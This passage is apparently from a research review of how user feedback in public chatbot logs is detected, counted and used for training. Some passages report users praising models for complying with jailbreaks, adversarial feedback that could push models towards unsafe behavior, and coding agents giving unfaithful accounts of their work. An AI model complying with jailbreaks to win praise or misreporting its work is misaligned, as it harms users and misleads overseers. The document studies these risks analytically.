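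Don-Yehiya and colleagues updated their pipeline in 2026, keeping the categories and replacing Mixtral with Qwen3-30B, a newer open model from Alibaba. They also added a filter to remove complaints that reflect one person's taste. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is real, but a model shouldn't learn to make all pasta vegan. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left 47.9% of the feedback. A human who reviewed 165 of these classifications judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. The review didn't measure how much feedback Qwen3 missed or wrongly detected.

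Neither group can tell whether the users were dissatisfied. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) could, because *Beyond Fluent Responses* uses 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer, and the task was to detect these messages. The score is roughly a detector's average precision as it goes from flagging only the messages it rates most likely to flagging all of them, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

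GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% with only the user's message, and 19.9% when it also received the chatbot's answer. In one error, it seems to have misclassified an ordinary change of topic as dissatisfaction. BERT-small, a tiny model that the researchers trained for the task, reached 33.1%, but it scored 32.0% from the chatbot's answer alone, so the user's reaction added only 1.1 points. Its score may also be inflated, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods, especially with very short reactions, such as "SHORTER" in response to a draft Instagram bio.

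These scores suggest that the text reveals only a small part of users' dissatisfaction, even to a much newer model. Many of the messages GPT-5.1 had to find may contain no complaint, because a dissatisfied user can just ask the next question. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5.1 is bad at finding explicit complaints.

Detecting when users change their minds is a separate difficulty. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) uses WildChat messages in which users contradict an earlier instruction without saying so. When not warned to look for conflicts, 16 models handled an average of only 19.79% of these cases correctly, and tended to follow the latest message. This tests the models' replies, so a detector that has been told what to look for may do better.

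### Which errors matter

For training, false alarms usually do more harm than misses, because a missed complaint only loses one example from a very large log, while a false alarm attaches a wrong label to an answer. If a detector takes the tenant's next question for a complaint, training may push the model away from a good email. Confusing praise with complaints would be worse, since the model would learn the opposite of what the user meant. Confusing two kinds of complaint only matters for methods that treat them differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that researchers can choose between training on a lot of rough data and training on a small set of the clearest cases.

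A few errors of the same kind can do more damage than many scattered ones. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user complained about a justified refusal, about 0.3% of the size of their final dataset of 186,000. When they left these cases uncorrected, their reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. However, correcting them lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

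For counting, false alarms and misses partly cancel out. What matters is the ratio of recall to precision, which gives the number of detected cases for each real one:

| Detector and test | Detected cases per 100 real ones |
|---|---|
| Mixtral, first pipeline | 133 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new prompt, dense set, binary results | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new prompt, dense set, merged three-way results | about 190 |
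| GPT-4o, SAT | 101 |
| GPT-4o, DSAT | 58 |

About a quarter of GPT-4o's satisfaction labels are wrong, but their total is almost exactly right. Its dissatisfaction labels are more precise, but their total is far too low. In principle, multiplying a count by precision and dividing it by recall corrects it, but only if the hand-labelled sample used to measure them resembles the log. The WildFeedback sample apparently didn't. The correction also can't help with a category that the detector never uses, because the count stays at zero. The first pipeline, for example, found no cases of "make aware without correction" in its test conversations.

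## How common feedback is and why the counts differ

About a third of the multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M seem to contain feedback. Published shares for this log and WildChat range from 13% to 49%, mainly because researchers define feedback differently, but also because they examine different conversations and use detectors that make different mistakes. All of these shares exclude conversations with only one user message.

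### Counts by conversation

The first five rows of the table come from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who used Mixtral for the automatic counts. The last row comes from Shi and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and the SAT and DSAT criteria.

| Log and method | With feedback | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, by hand, all conversations drawn | 77 | 300 | 25.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, by hand, after filtering | 77 | 223 | 34.5% |
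| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mixtral, whole log | 115,312 | 334,319 | 34.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mixtral, first 1,000 | 454 | 1,000 | 45.4% |
| WildChat, Mixtral, first 1,000 | 485 | 1,000 | 48.5% |
| WildChat, GPT-4o | up to 19,029 | 148,715 | up to 12.8% |

The two hand counts differ only in their denominator. Of the 300 conversations drawn, the annotator skipped 77 that were offensive or not in English (coincidentally, 77 is also the number found to contain feedback). The annotator never checked the skipped conversations for feedback, so 34.5% is the fairer figure, though it describes only inoffensive conversations in English. Don-Yehiya and colleagues write "about 30%", which lies between the two. With a sample this small, chance could move the share by about six percentage points either way.

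Mixtral's share for the whole log is also 34.5%, but this doesn't confirm the hand count, because the hand-labelled conversations come from the very start of the log. Mixtral flagged 45.4% there, well above what the annotator found. The gap between 45.4% and 34.5% is far too large to be chance, so the start of the log differs from the rest. The WildChat figure also comes from the start of its log, so it too may be too high for the whole log. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that feedback is about equally common in the two logs, and the counts of 454 and 485 are close enough to support this, at least for the first thousand conversations of each.

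The 12.8% for WildChat adds the 5,447 conversations in which Shi and colleagues found at least one satisfied message to the 13,582 in which they found at least one dissatisfied message. This counts any conversation with both kinds twice, so the real share of flagged conversations is between 9.1% and 12.8%. They also report 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, although the full first release has more than 400,000, so they presumably used a smaller version or a subset.

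### Counts by message

A conversation with 20 user messages counts as containing feedback even if only one of them is a complaint, so the share of conversations with feedback depends heavily on their length. The share of messages with feedback is easier to compare. Below, "reply" means any user message after the first.

Two more studies counted messages in WildChat. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 replies from the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort all the user messages in multi-turn conversations. Of these, 27.1% were opening requests, 40.4% were new requests, 26.5% were "re-attempts with feedback", 4.8% were re-attempts without feedback (the same request again) and 1.25% were praise.

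The next table converts all four counts into shares of replies. Repeated requests count as negative, as they do under the five categories.

| | Log | Negative | Positive | Negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | 5.8% | 1.7% | 3.4 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 16% | 1.0% | 15 |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat-4.8M, filtered | 17% | 1% | 17 |
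| Jin and colleagues | WildChat | 43% | 1.7% | 25 |

(Two rows are approximate. The LMSYS row divides the detected cases by 1.02 million replies, a number that follows from the log's average of 2.02 user messages per conversation. The first row assumes that Shi and colleagues' total of 628,467 messages includes the opening ones.)

Praise appears in 1% to 2% of replies in all four studies. The share of negative feedback differs by a factor of seven across the studies, even though three of them use versions of the same log.

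Most of this difference probably comes from the prompts. Peng and colleagues tell their labeller to accept only strong, explicit evidence and to treat a further question without clear cues as neutral. Jin and colleagues give their labeller the user's opening request and the later message, but not the model's answer, so it can't check whether the user is asking for something the answer lacked. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues classify the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, while under the grounding scheme it would only be a follow-up.

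Jin and colleagues would probably count the tenant's "By when should he reply?" as feedback, and Peng and colleagues would probably count it as neutral. Follow-up questions like this one make up about 14% of Peng and colleagues' neutral messages. Counting them as feedback would raise Peng and colleagues' total from 18% of replies to almost 30%.

Filtering may also affect the counts. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations, and removed conversations with long histories and user queries of fewer than five words. If the five-word minimum also applied to users' replies to the model, it removed feedback such as "Thanks" and "That's wrong" before they counted it.

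Even the lowest of these shares is far above the rate at which users usually click rating buttons. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, clicked thumbs up or down on only about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

The 17.8% from Saito and colleagues is close to the 16% and 17% in the table, but it is based on users' own reports and includes users who never mentioned their dissatisfaction in the conversation. The two groups of messages may therefore overlap very little.

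### Correcting a count for detector errors

Mixtral found 173,859 pieces of feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its precision and recall on the hand-labelled test conversations, 0.43 and 0.58, allow a rough correction:

real cases ≈ detected cases × precision / recall = 173,859 × 0.43 / 0.58 ≈ 129,000

The multiplication gives about 75,000 detected cases that are real. These are only 58% of all real cases, so dividing by 0.58 gives the total, about 129,000. By this estimate, the published dataset contains about 99,000 false alarms and lacks about 54,000 real cases. The corrected rate is about 13 cases per 100 replies, down from 17.

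The strict rule for matching quotes doesn't affect this total, because a near miss lowers precision and recall together. (Using the test set's 134 detected and 101 marked cases directly gives 131,000. The difference is rounding.)

The correction's main weakness is that it assumes the same ratio holds for the whole log. The test conversations were in English, inoffensive and from the start of the log, where Mixtral flagged more conversations than elsewhere. If feedback really is rarer in the rest, false alarms probably make up a larger share of what Mixtral found there, and 129,000 is too high. But if Mixtral flagged fewer conversations because it misses more complaints in other languages, 129,000 could be too low. The correction also works only for the number of cases, because the researchers didn't measure precision and recall for whole conversations.

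The same calculation raises Shi and colleagues' total from 7.5% of replies to about 12%, because GPT-4o missed about half of the dissatisfied messages in their test sample. The new total is very close to the corrected figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which suggests that detector errors explain a good part of the gap between these two studies. The agreement may be luck, though, since the test sample contained a much higher share of complaints than the log does. Detector errors can't explain Jin and colleagues' much higher figure, for which the paper gives no precision or recall.

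### Which kinds are common

The 101 cases that the first study's annotator found divide as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | 13 |
| Positive | 9 |

More than a third of the 101 are repeated requests, which contain no explicit criticism. Another quarter are requests for missing information, the category that other schemes are most likely to reject. Only 31 are messages in which the user tells the model it was wrong. Across the whole log, Mixtral also assigned the first two categories most often and found few positive cases or complaints without a correction.

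The hand count had 92 negative cases and 9 positive ones, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Mixtral's ratio for the whole log was about 15 to 1, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the two ratios similar. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the hand count had only nine positive cases.

Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often just end the conversation, so many good answers get no reply at all, and this ratio doesn't show that models gave 15 bad answers for every good one. It does leave little praise to train on. Mixtral's output contains only about 10,600 positive cases from a log of a million conversations.

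### Feedback in later messages

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. The table shows how many of the messages at each position were feedback.

| User message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
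| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These shares are much higher than any in the previous tables, and they can't serve as base rates. The LMSYS conversations are only those in which the first study had already found feedback. They leave out another 146 that the first study's annotator read and found no feedback in. Including those lowers the share for the second message from 58% to about 20%, assuming that Liu and colleagues would have found no feedback in them either.

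It is less clear how Liu and colleagues chose the WildChat conversations. They write that they drew the 34 at random to get roughly 200 feedback instances for each log. But a plain random draw would have included about 20 conversations with a single user message, and all 34 have at least two. Even among multi-turn conversations, a feedback rate of 88% for the second message is about twice the rate that Jin and colleagues found for replies using very broad labels. Drawing until they reached a target wouldn't explain this. They may have drawn from long conversations or from ones that a detector had flagged, but they don't say so.

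The rise over a conversation is more believable than the levels, though there is little evidence for it. In WildChat the share starts so high that it can hardly rise. In LMSYS-Chat-1M it rises from 58% to 96%, but the last figure is based on 25 messages from at most 17 conversations. Jin and colleagues find a similar pattern in a far larger set, where re-attempts with feedback make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn, compared with 26.5% overall. But their labeller compares each message with the opening request, so this may partly show that people in long conversations keep working on one task.

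Conversations with feedback are also longer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report an average of 5.5 turns, against 2 for the whole log. This comparison overstates the difference because the average for the whole log includes single-message conversations. The published totals imply an average of about 3.3 turns for multi-turn conversations in which Mixtral found no feedback.

Feedback can become more common later in a conversation without users becoming more critical. If the first email had been right, the tenant would have sent it and left. People still writing after five messages are more likely to have an unsolved problem, so later messages come from a different mix of users. Long conversations also give users more chances to complain, and they may complain again if the model fails to fix a mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines sessions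 in which users challenged a coding agent's account of its work. (A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs programs by itself.) After the first challenge, 30.7% of the users' remaining messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% in a comparison sample.

### Whether better models get more feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback becomes more common as models improve, because users expect more and talk to the models more naturally. As evidence, they compare LMSYS-Chat-1M with the Self-Feeding Chatbot of 2019. Petrak and colleagues found 11 pieces of feedback in a random sample of 100 Self-Feeding Chatbot conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, there were 92 in 223 conversations, or 41 per 100, excluding praise, which Petrak and colleagues didn't count.

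Part of the gap comes from the changed definition of "ask for clarification". Without that category, LMSYS-Chat-1M still has 30 cases per 100 conversations. Almost everything else differed too, which is a larger problem for the comparison. The 2019 chatbot asked for feedback itself, so users had less reason to offer any unprompted. Visitors to the LMSYS site mostly came to try out models, often on programming tasks where a wrong answer is easy to notice. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of replies per conversation.

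Don-Yehiya and colleagues rule out the explanation that the old chatbot made too few mistakes to complain about. Its 100 conversations contained 48 errors, and users reacted to at most about a quarter of them. Showing that users of newer models are more willing to react would require calculating this fraction for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but nobody has marked the errors in that log. A better test would compare strong and weak models within the log, since all 25 models in it served the same site over the same five months.

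Logs from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question either. Peng and colleagues' sample comes from a release that runs to July 2025, but they don't separate old models from new ones or apply the same prompt to the earlier release, so there is no comparable figure for their 18%.

The highest recent figure comes from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. With interruptions included, the share was 50%. That is nearly three times the negative share in Peng and colleagues' chat sample, though the models in *SWE-chat* were far more capable.

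This difference comes from the nature of the work and the users, not from the models' ability. A programming session involves many small decisions, and the agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users often had to correct a choice after the agent had made it. The developers were also early adopters working on open-source projects, and many of them were what Baumann and colleagues call "expert nitpickers". Despite the frequent pushback, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The rate of interruptions stayed about the same over the eight months of the log.

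Estimates for coding agents also vary with the definition. In the comparison sample from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which dates from the same year as SWE-chat, 17.9% of messages expressed dissatisfaction. A developer who calmly writes "use the other function" is pushing back but may not sound dissatisfied. Until someone applies one definition to similar conversations from several years, readers could easily mistake a change in definition for a change in user behavior.

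## Which prompts and users the feedback comes from

Some requests draw more feedback than others, and some users give much more feedback than others. A model trained on the answers that received feedback therefore learns from a selection of requests and users that doesn't represent the whole log.

Liu and colleagues compared three groups of prompts from each of the two main logs: 1,000 whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints, and 1,000 chosen at random. They used their GPT-4o-mini detector to find the praise and complaints, so the first two groups contain many misclassified prompts. If these errors are mostly random, the true differences between the groups are larger than the measured ones.

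### Toxic prompts and refusals

The researchers scored each prompt with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how rude or offensive a text will seem to readers. In both logs, prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of these prompts and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request. Prompts whose answers drew complaints were also slightly more toxic than random ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not in WildChat.

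Perspective API scores the wording of a prompt, so a polite request for something dangerous can score low and a crude story can score high. Stories probably account for many of the high scores in WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* classifies 34% of the log's English conversations as requests for fiction, and these include 71% of the English conversations that the dataset labels toxic. Praise for an erotic story is a different problem from praise for instructions on committing a crime, although a developer might not want to train on either.

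In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users with improper requests usually got what they asked for. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user's message in 15,925 conversations with Vicuna-13B and an answer in 13,463. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the counts were 831 and 53. Some users may have sought out a compliant model. The tool flagged user messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3% for the smaller default version, though repeated prompts may explain part of this gap.

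Refusals were too rare to explain many of the complaints. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by grouping similar answers, and found that they made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. The rate barely differed between praised, criticised and random answers. Most complaints were evidently about failed attempts to help. Even so, Peng and colleagues found that a few complaints about refusals can do damage in training.

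### Prompt quality

Liu and colleagues also scored the prompts against a checklist of seven criteria from the method used to create the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table shows the score for each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the mean of all seven.

| | LMSYS, random | LMSYS, complaint | LMSYS, praise | WildChat, random | WildChat, complaint | WildChat, praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.312 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
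| Domain knowledge | 0.346 | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.388 | 0.376 | 0.284 |
| Complexity | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.142 |
| Problem solving | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.168 |
| Creativity | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.210 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.546 |
| Technical accuracy | 0.190 | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.128 |
| Real-world use | 0.888 | 0.708 | 0.610 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
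| **Mean** | **0.311** | **0.231** | **0.181** | **0.314** | **0.317** | **0.331** |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random prompts have the highest mean and prompts that led to praise have the lowest. Liu and colleagues read these low-scoring prompts and found that many were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model past its safety training. These users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

In WildChat the order is reversed, but the three means are very close. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildChat users may have been praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests. The detailed scores only partly support this. Praised prompts in WildChat are more complex than random ones, but less specific and less technical. Their mean is highest mainly because they score 0.546 for creativity, against 0.236 for random prompts. Without that criterion their mean would be 0.295, against 0.327 for both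 other groups, and they would rank last in both logs. The difference between the logs therefore seems to come largely from WildChat's creative writing. The detector may also have contributed by mistaking enthusiastic lines in a roleplay for praise.

The checklist was built to pick hard test questions, so a low score doesn't make a prompt bad. The tenant's request for a short email would probably meet the real-world criterion and few others. LIMA, a small, carefully selected training set, has a mean score of 0.316, about the same as random WildChat prompts. The scores still suggest that specific and technical requests would make up a smaller share of a training set built from praised answers than of the whole log.

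### Users who stay silent

A user's silence is even weaker evidence of a good answer than praise. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and the remaining 9% were mixed. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so many users never had the chance to object. But even in longer conversations, users did not overtly react to half of the failures.

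These figures depend on a model's classification of conversations as failures, which may be too broad. The most common type of failure is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation, but users also leave this way when they have what they need. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on which conversations had failed (a kappa of 0.84), but they worked from the same summaries and had developed the guidelines together, so their agreement is only weak evidence that people would agree with them.

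Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is informative. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is uninformative because no user was there to react.

Complaints also come disproportionately from certain kinds of work, so developers will learn more from them about failures in code than in creative writing. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see an error. Creative writing was more closely associated with answers that looked plausible but missed what the user wanted, and the mismatch went unnoticed.

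Visible failures are also more common in conversations with skilled users. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model rate how skilfully people used the chatbot in about 27,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M. After removing two unusual groups of prompts, they found failures in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users, and 59% of these failures were visible. With the least fluent users, 24% of conversations had failures, and 12% of these were visible. Multiplying these rates gives a visible failure in about 38% of conversations with the most fluent users and 3% with the least fluent.

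Part of this gap comes from the method, because the model counted refining and questioning answers as signs of fluency. Fluent users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Beginners' problems are still probably underrepresented in the complaints, since beginners more often accept a poor answer.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that WildFeedback may underrepresent people who were content with the answers. They recommend adding feedback from satisfied and neutral users, or simulating it.

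### Heavy users and templates

A small number of people produced much of WildChat. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2% of the users who requested fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 users requested fiction, so roughly 200 people produced more than a quarter of the English conversations in the log. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%.

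Some of these people requested nearly the same story repeatedly, sometimes for months. One user sent more than 30 versions of a prompt about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994. Under the five categories, a repeated request within a conversation counts as a complaint. The fiction researchers argue that many of these users were enjoying the variations. They can't confirm this from the text, but if they are right, some of the apparent complaints in WildChat come from satisfied readers.

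The later release has the same problem on a larger scale. To exclude shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed addresses with more than 161 conversations or an implausible number of countries, states or languages. These 3,099 addresses were fewer than 0.2% of the total but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public log. The paper then compared the remaining conversations, up to September 2024, with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

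Two templates supplied 22% of the conversations in Potts and Sudhof's fluency sample. One was a viral prompt for writing image descriptions for Midjourney, an image generator. The other came from a bot in group chats on Blockman Go, a gaming platform, and appears in an estimated 200,000 or more conversations in the full log. Successive messages in those chats seem to come from different players, so a "thanks" may be meant for another player.

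Heavy users' share of LMSYS-Chat-1M is harder to determine. The log averages about five conversations per internet address, but the fields that Zheng and colleagues list for each record don't include a user identifier. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also describes the dataset's metadata as limited. Researchers can't cap the number of conversations per address, as they can, at least roughly, in WildChat. English is the most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M, followed by Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. The studies of silence, fluency and fiction all used English conversations, so their findings may not hold for people writing in other languages.

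### Safeguards and what they miss

Shi and colleagues use two safeguards against harmful feedback. They filter out some conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool, and when a model writes a new answer to suit a user's preferences, they add "The response should be safe" to its instructions. Those instructions may still include the harmful preference, and the model could follow either one. They write that this approach is "not foolproof" and that a model could still learn from malicious requests, such as a demand for unfiltered answers.

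Moderation tools also miss a lot of harmful content. OpenAI's tool flagged 5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zheng and colleagues found many harmful ones it had missed. They built a small test around toxic messages that one version of the tool had missed. The next version scored 0.36 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was deliberately difficult, so the tool does better on ordinary toxic text.

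Liu and colleagues took the simpler precaution of building their main method on complaints alone, because praise was associated with toxic and low-scoring prompts. This avoids rewarding a model for complying with a jailbreak, but it makes the data even less representative of satisfied users. Some doubtful prompts also remain, since the prompts that led to complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M were more toxic and lower-scoring than random ones.

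None of these measures would stop a user who deliberately gives false feedback in harmless language. A filter would find nothing offensive in a message telling a model that a correct date is wrong. The risk grows when a model keeps learning from its users, because they can see what works and try again. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on users' next messages and warn that their method can't by itself tell benign from adversarial feedback, so users could exploit it to push a model towards unsafe behavior over time. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, but don't present this as a tested defence.

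### Privacy and consent

People tell chatbots private things, and automatic removal of names and addresses doesn't catch all of them. *Trust No Bot* (2024) reports "deeply personal self-disclosures" in WildChat. Its authors notified WildChat's maintainers before publication. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, the maintainers then took steps to remove the material.

Removing direct identifiers may not be enough to protect users' privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to search 1.24 million user messages from ChatGPT histories and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Few messages stated the user's age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). People mostly revealed personal information through context, while asking for help with money, health or relationships. The rate may differ in the public logs, but they contain the same kinds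 of request. Corrections could be especially revealing, because users often correct an answer by adding facts about their own situation.

Users of both services had consented to publication, but the fiction researchers doubt that everyone who accepted WildChat's terms read or fully understood them. They add that free access without an account may have attracted people who couldn't afford ChatGPT or lived where it was banned, as well as people who wanted to test its limits. Exposure could be especially harmful to some of these users. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained on such conversations could leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research.

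WildChat's metadata makes it harder to keep users from being identified. Each conversation comes with a coded IP address, an approximate location and browser details. Researchers need the codes to limit the influence of heavy users, but the codes also link each person's conversations, and details that reveal little separately may identify someone once they are linked.

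## Training on praised and rejected answers

The simplest way to train on naturally occurring feedback is to use only whether it is positive or negative. Developers train a model to imitate answers that users praised, and can then train it to avoid answers that users rejected. In the tenant's conversation, "Perfect, thank you" makes the email with the Friday deadline an example to imitate, and "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" makes the first draft an example to avoid.

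Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried both steps in 2024 and reported improvements. Liu and colleagues later trained two models on praised and rejected answers and got mixed results. One model scored lower on a benchmark than it had before the training.

### Imitating praised answers

Imitation here means supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a conversation *x* and the praised answer *y* that came next. Training reduces −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model would write *y* given *x*. The user's praise is used only to select examples.

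Praise often comes only after the user has corrected earlier answers, which limits what a model can learn from it. The tenant says thank you after three corrections, so training on her example teaches a model to add a deadline when asked, but not to write a good email at the first attempt.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the roughly 10,600 cases of praise that Mixtral had found in LMSYS-Chat-1M, set aside a fifth for validation, and trained on the other 8,448. They fine-tuned EleutherAI's Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B, and Mistral-7B, where the numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters. All three were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The researchers trained each model for up to 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the validation examples.

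The test used prompts from OpenAssistant, a public set of assistant conversations. Each fine-tuned model and its untuned base answered the same prompts. An in-house annotator compared 100 pairs of answers per model without knowing which version wrote which answer. GPT-4 and two reward models, FsfairX and Eurus, also compared answers as automated judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the fine-tuned model.

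| Judge | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 69% | 81.5% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 74% | 78% |
| FsfairX | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| Eurus | 31% | 38% | 70% |

All four judges rated Mistral-7B higher after fine-tuning. They disagreed about the Pythia models, and Eurus clearly rated the untuned versions higher. The researchers suspect that the reward models had only seen answers from stronger models and so couldn't properly rate answers from weak ones. That is plausible, since GPT-4's judgements matched the human's, but the human judgements all came from one person.

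The researchers also conclude that larger models gained more. GPT-4's figures fit this, while the human preferred fine-tuning most often for the middle model. With only 100 pairs, each human figure could be off by about eight percentage points, so 81.5% and 77% are too close to rank. (The paper gives odds of less than one in 100 million that chance produced any of its results. For 69 wins in 100, the odds are actually about one in 5,000, which is still strong evidence.)

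### The comparison with random chats

Improving on a base model is easy, because training on almost any collection of chats would teach it to answer and stop. Without that training, a base model given the tenant's request might continue it with another paragraph of the request, or write an answer and then invent her reply. Training on the chats would also transfer some of the ability of the models that wrote the answers, which is called distillation.

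Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore trained a second Mistral-7B on the same number of chats drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The next table compares it with the model trained on praised answers. The last row shows the result of adding rejected answers through KTO, described below. All figures are win rates against the untuned Mistral-7B.

| Training data | Eurus | FsfairX | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
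| Random chats | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised answers, then KTO | 74% | 75% | 79% |

If fine-tuning made no difference, the win rate would be about 50%. Fine-tuning on random chats raised it by 14, 18 and 25 points according to the three judges, and fine-tuning on praised answers raised it by 20, 22 and 28. Random chats alone therefore produced 70% to 89% of the improvement, and users' praise can account for at most the remaining three to six points.

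Praise may not explain all of this remainder either. Praised answers always come from conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, while two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have only one user message. Some of the test prompts were also ongoing conversations, so the praised set gave the model more relevant training unless the random sample contained equally long conversations. Users may also have praised the better models in the log more often. In that case praise would be a useful filter, but a developer could get the same benefit by picking those models' answers directly.

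Errors in the labels, by contrast, may have reduced the praised set's lead over the random chats. Mixtral's detections were wrong more often than right in the hand-labelled test, so the praised set probably contains many answers that nobody praised. Chance may also have affected the results, because the comparison used only one training run of each kind. If the automated judges compared answers to about 1,000 prompts, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance, though a gap of six probably wouldn't be. A side-by-side human comparison of the two fine-tuned models' answers would have been more convincing than three automated comparisons with the base model.

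The benefit of chat data also depends on what the model can already do. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a recent model that already follows instructions well, on the logged answers in WildFeedback. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. On Arena-Hard, its score fell from 9.0 to 3.1 on the hard prompts and also fell on creative writing. The researchers note that some of the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that users were dissatisfied in over half of the conversations. The researchers did not select only praised answers. Doing so would presumably have removed many of the worst examples, but the rest would still have come from models weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of the benchmarks.

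### How KTO uses single answers

Fine-tuning on praise leaves out the complaints, which are far more common. KTO can use both, and unlike DPO it doesn't need them in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define it as training that minimises the average, over all examples, of this loss:

```
loss = λ − v(x, y)

v(x, y) = λD · σ(β · (r − z0))    if the answer is good
v(x, y) = λU · σ(β · (z0 − r))    if the answer is bad

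r  = log [ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ]
z0 = KL( π(y'|x) ‖ πref(y'|x) )
```

- π is the model in training, and πref is a frozen copy from before the training began.
- *r* measures how much more likely the model has become to write this answer. It starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely.
- *z*0 is the reference point. It measures how far the model's answers in general (*y'*) have moved away from those of the frozen copy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
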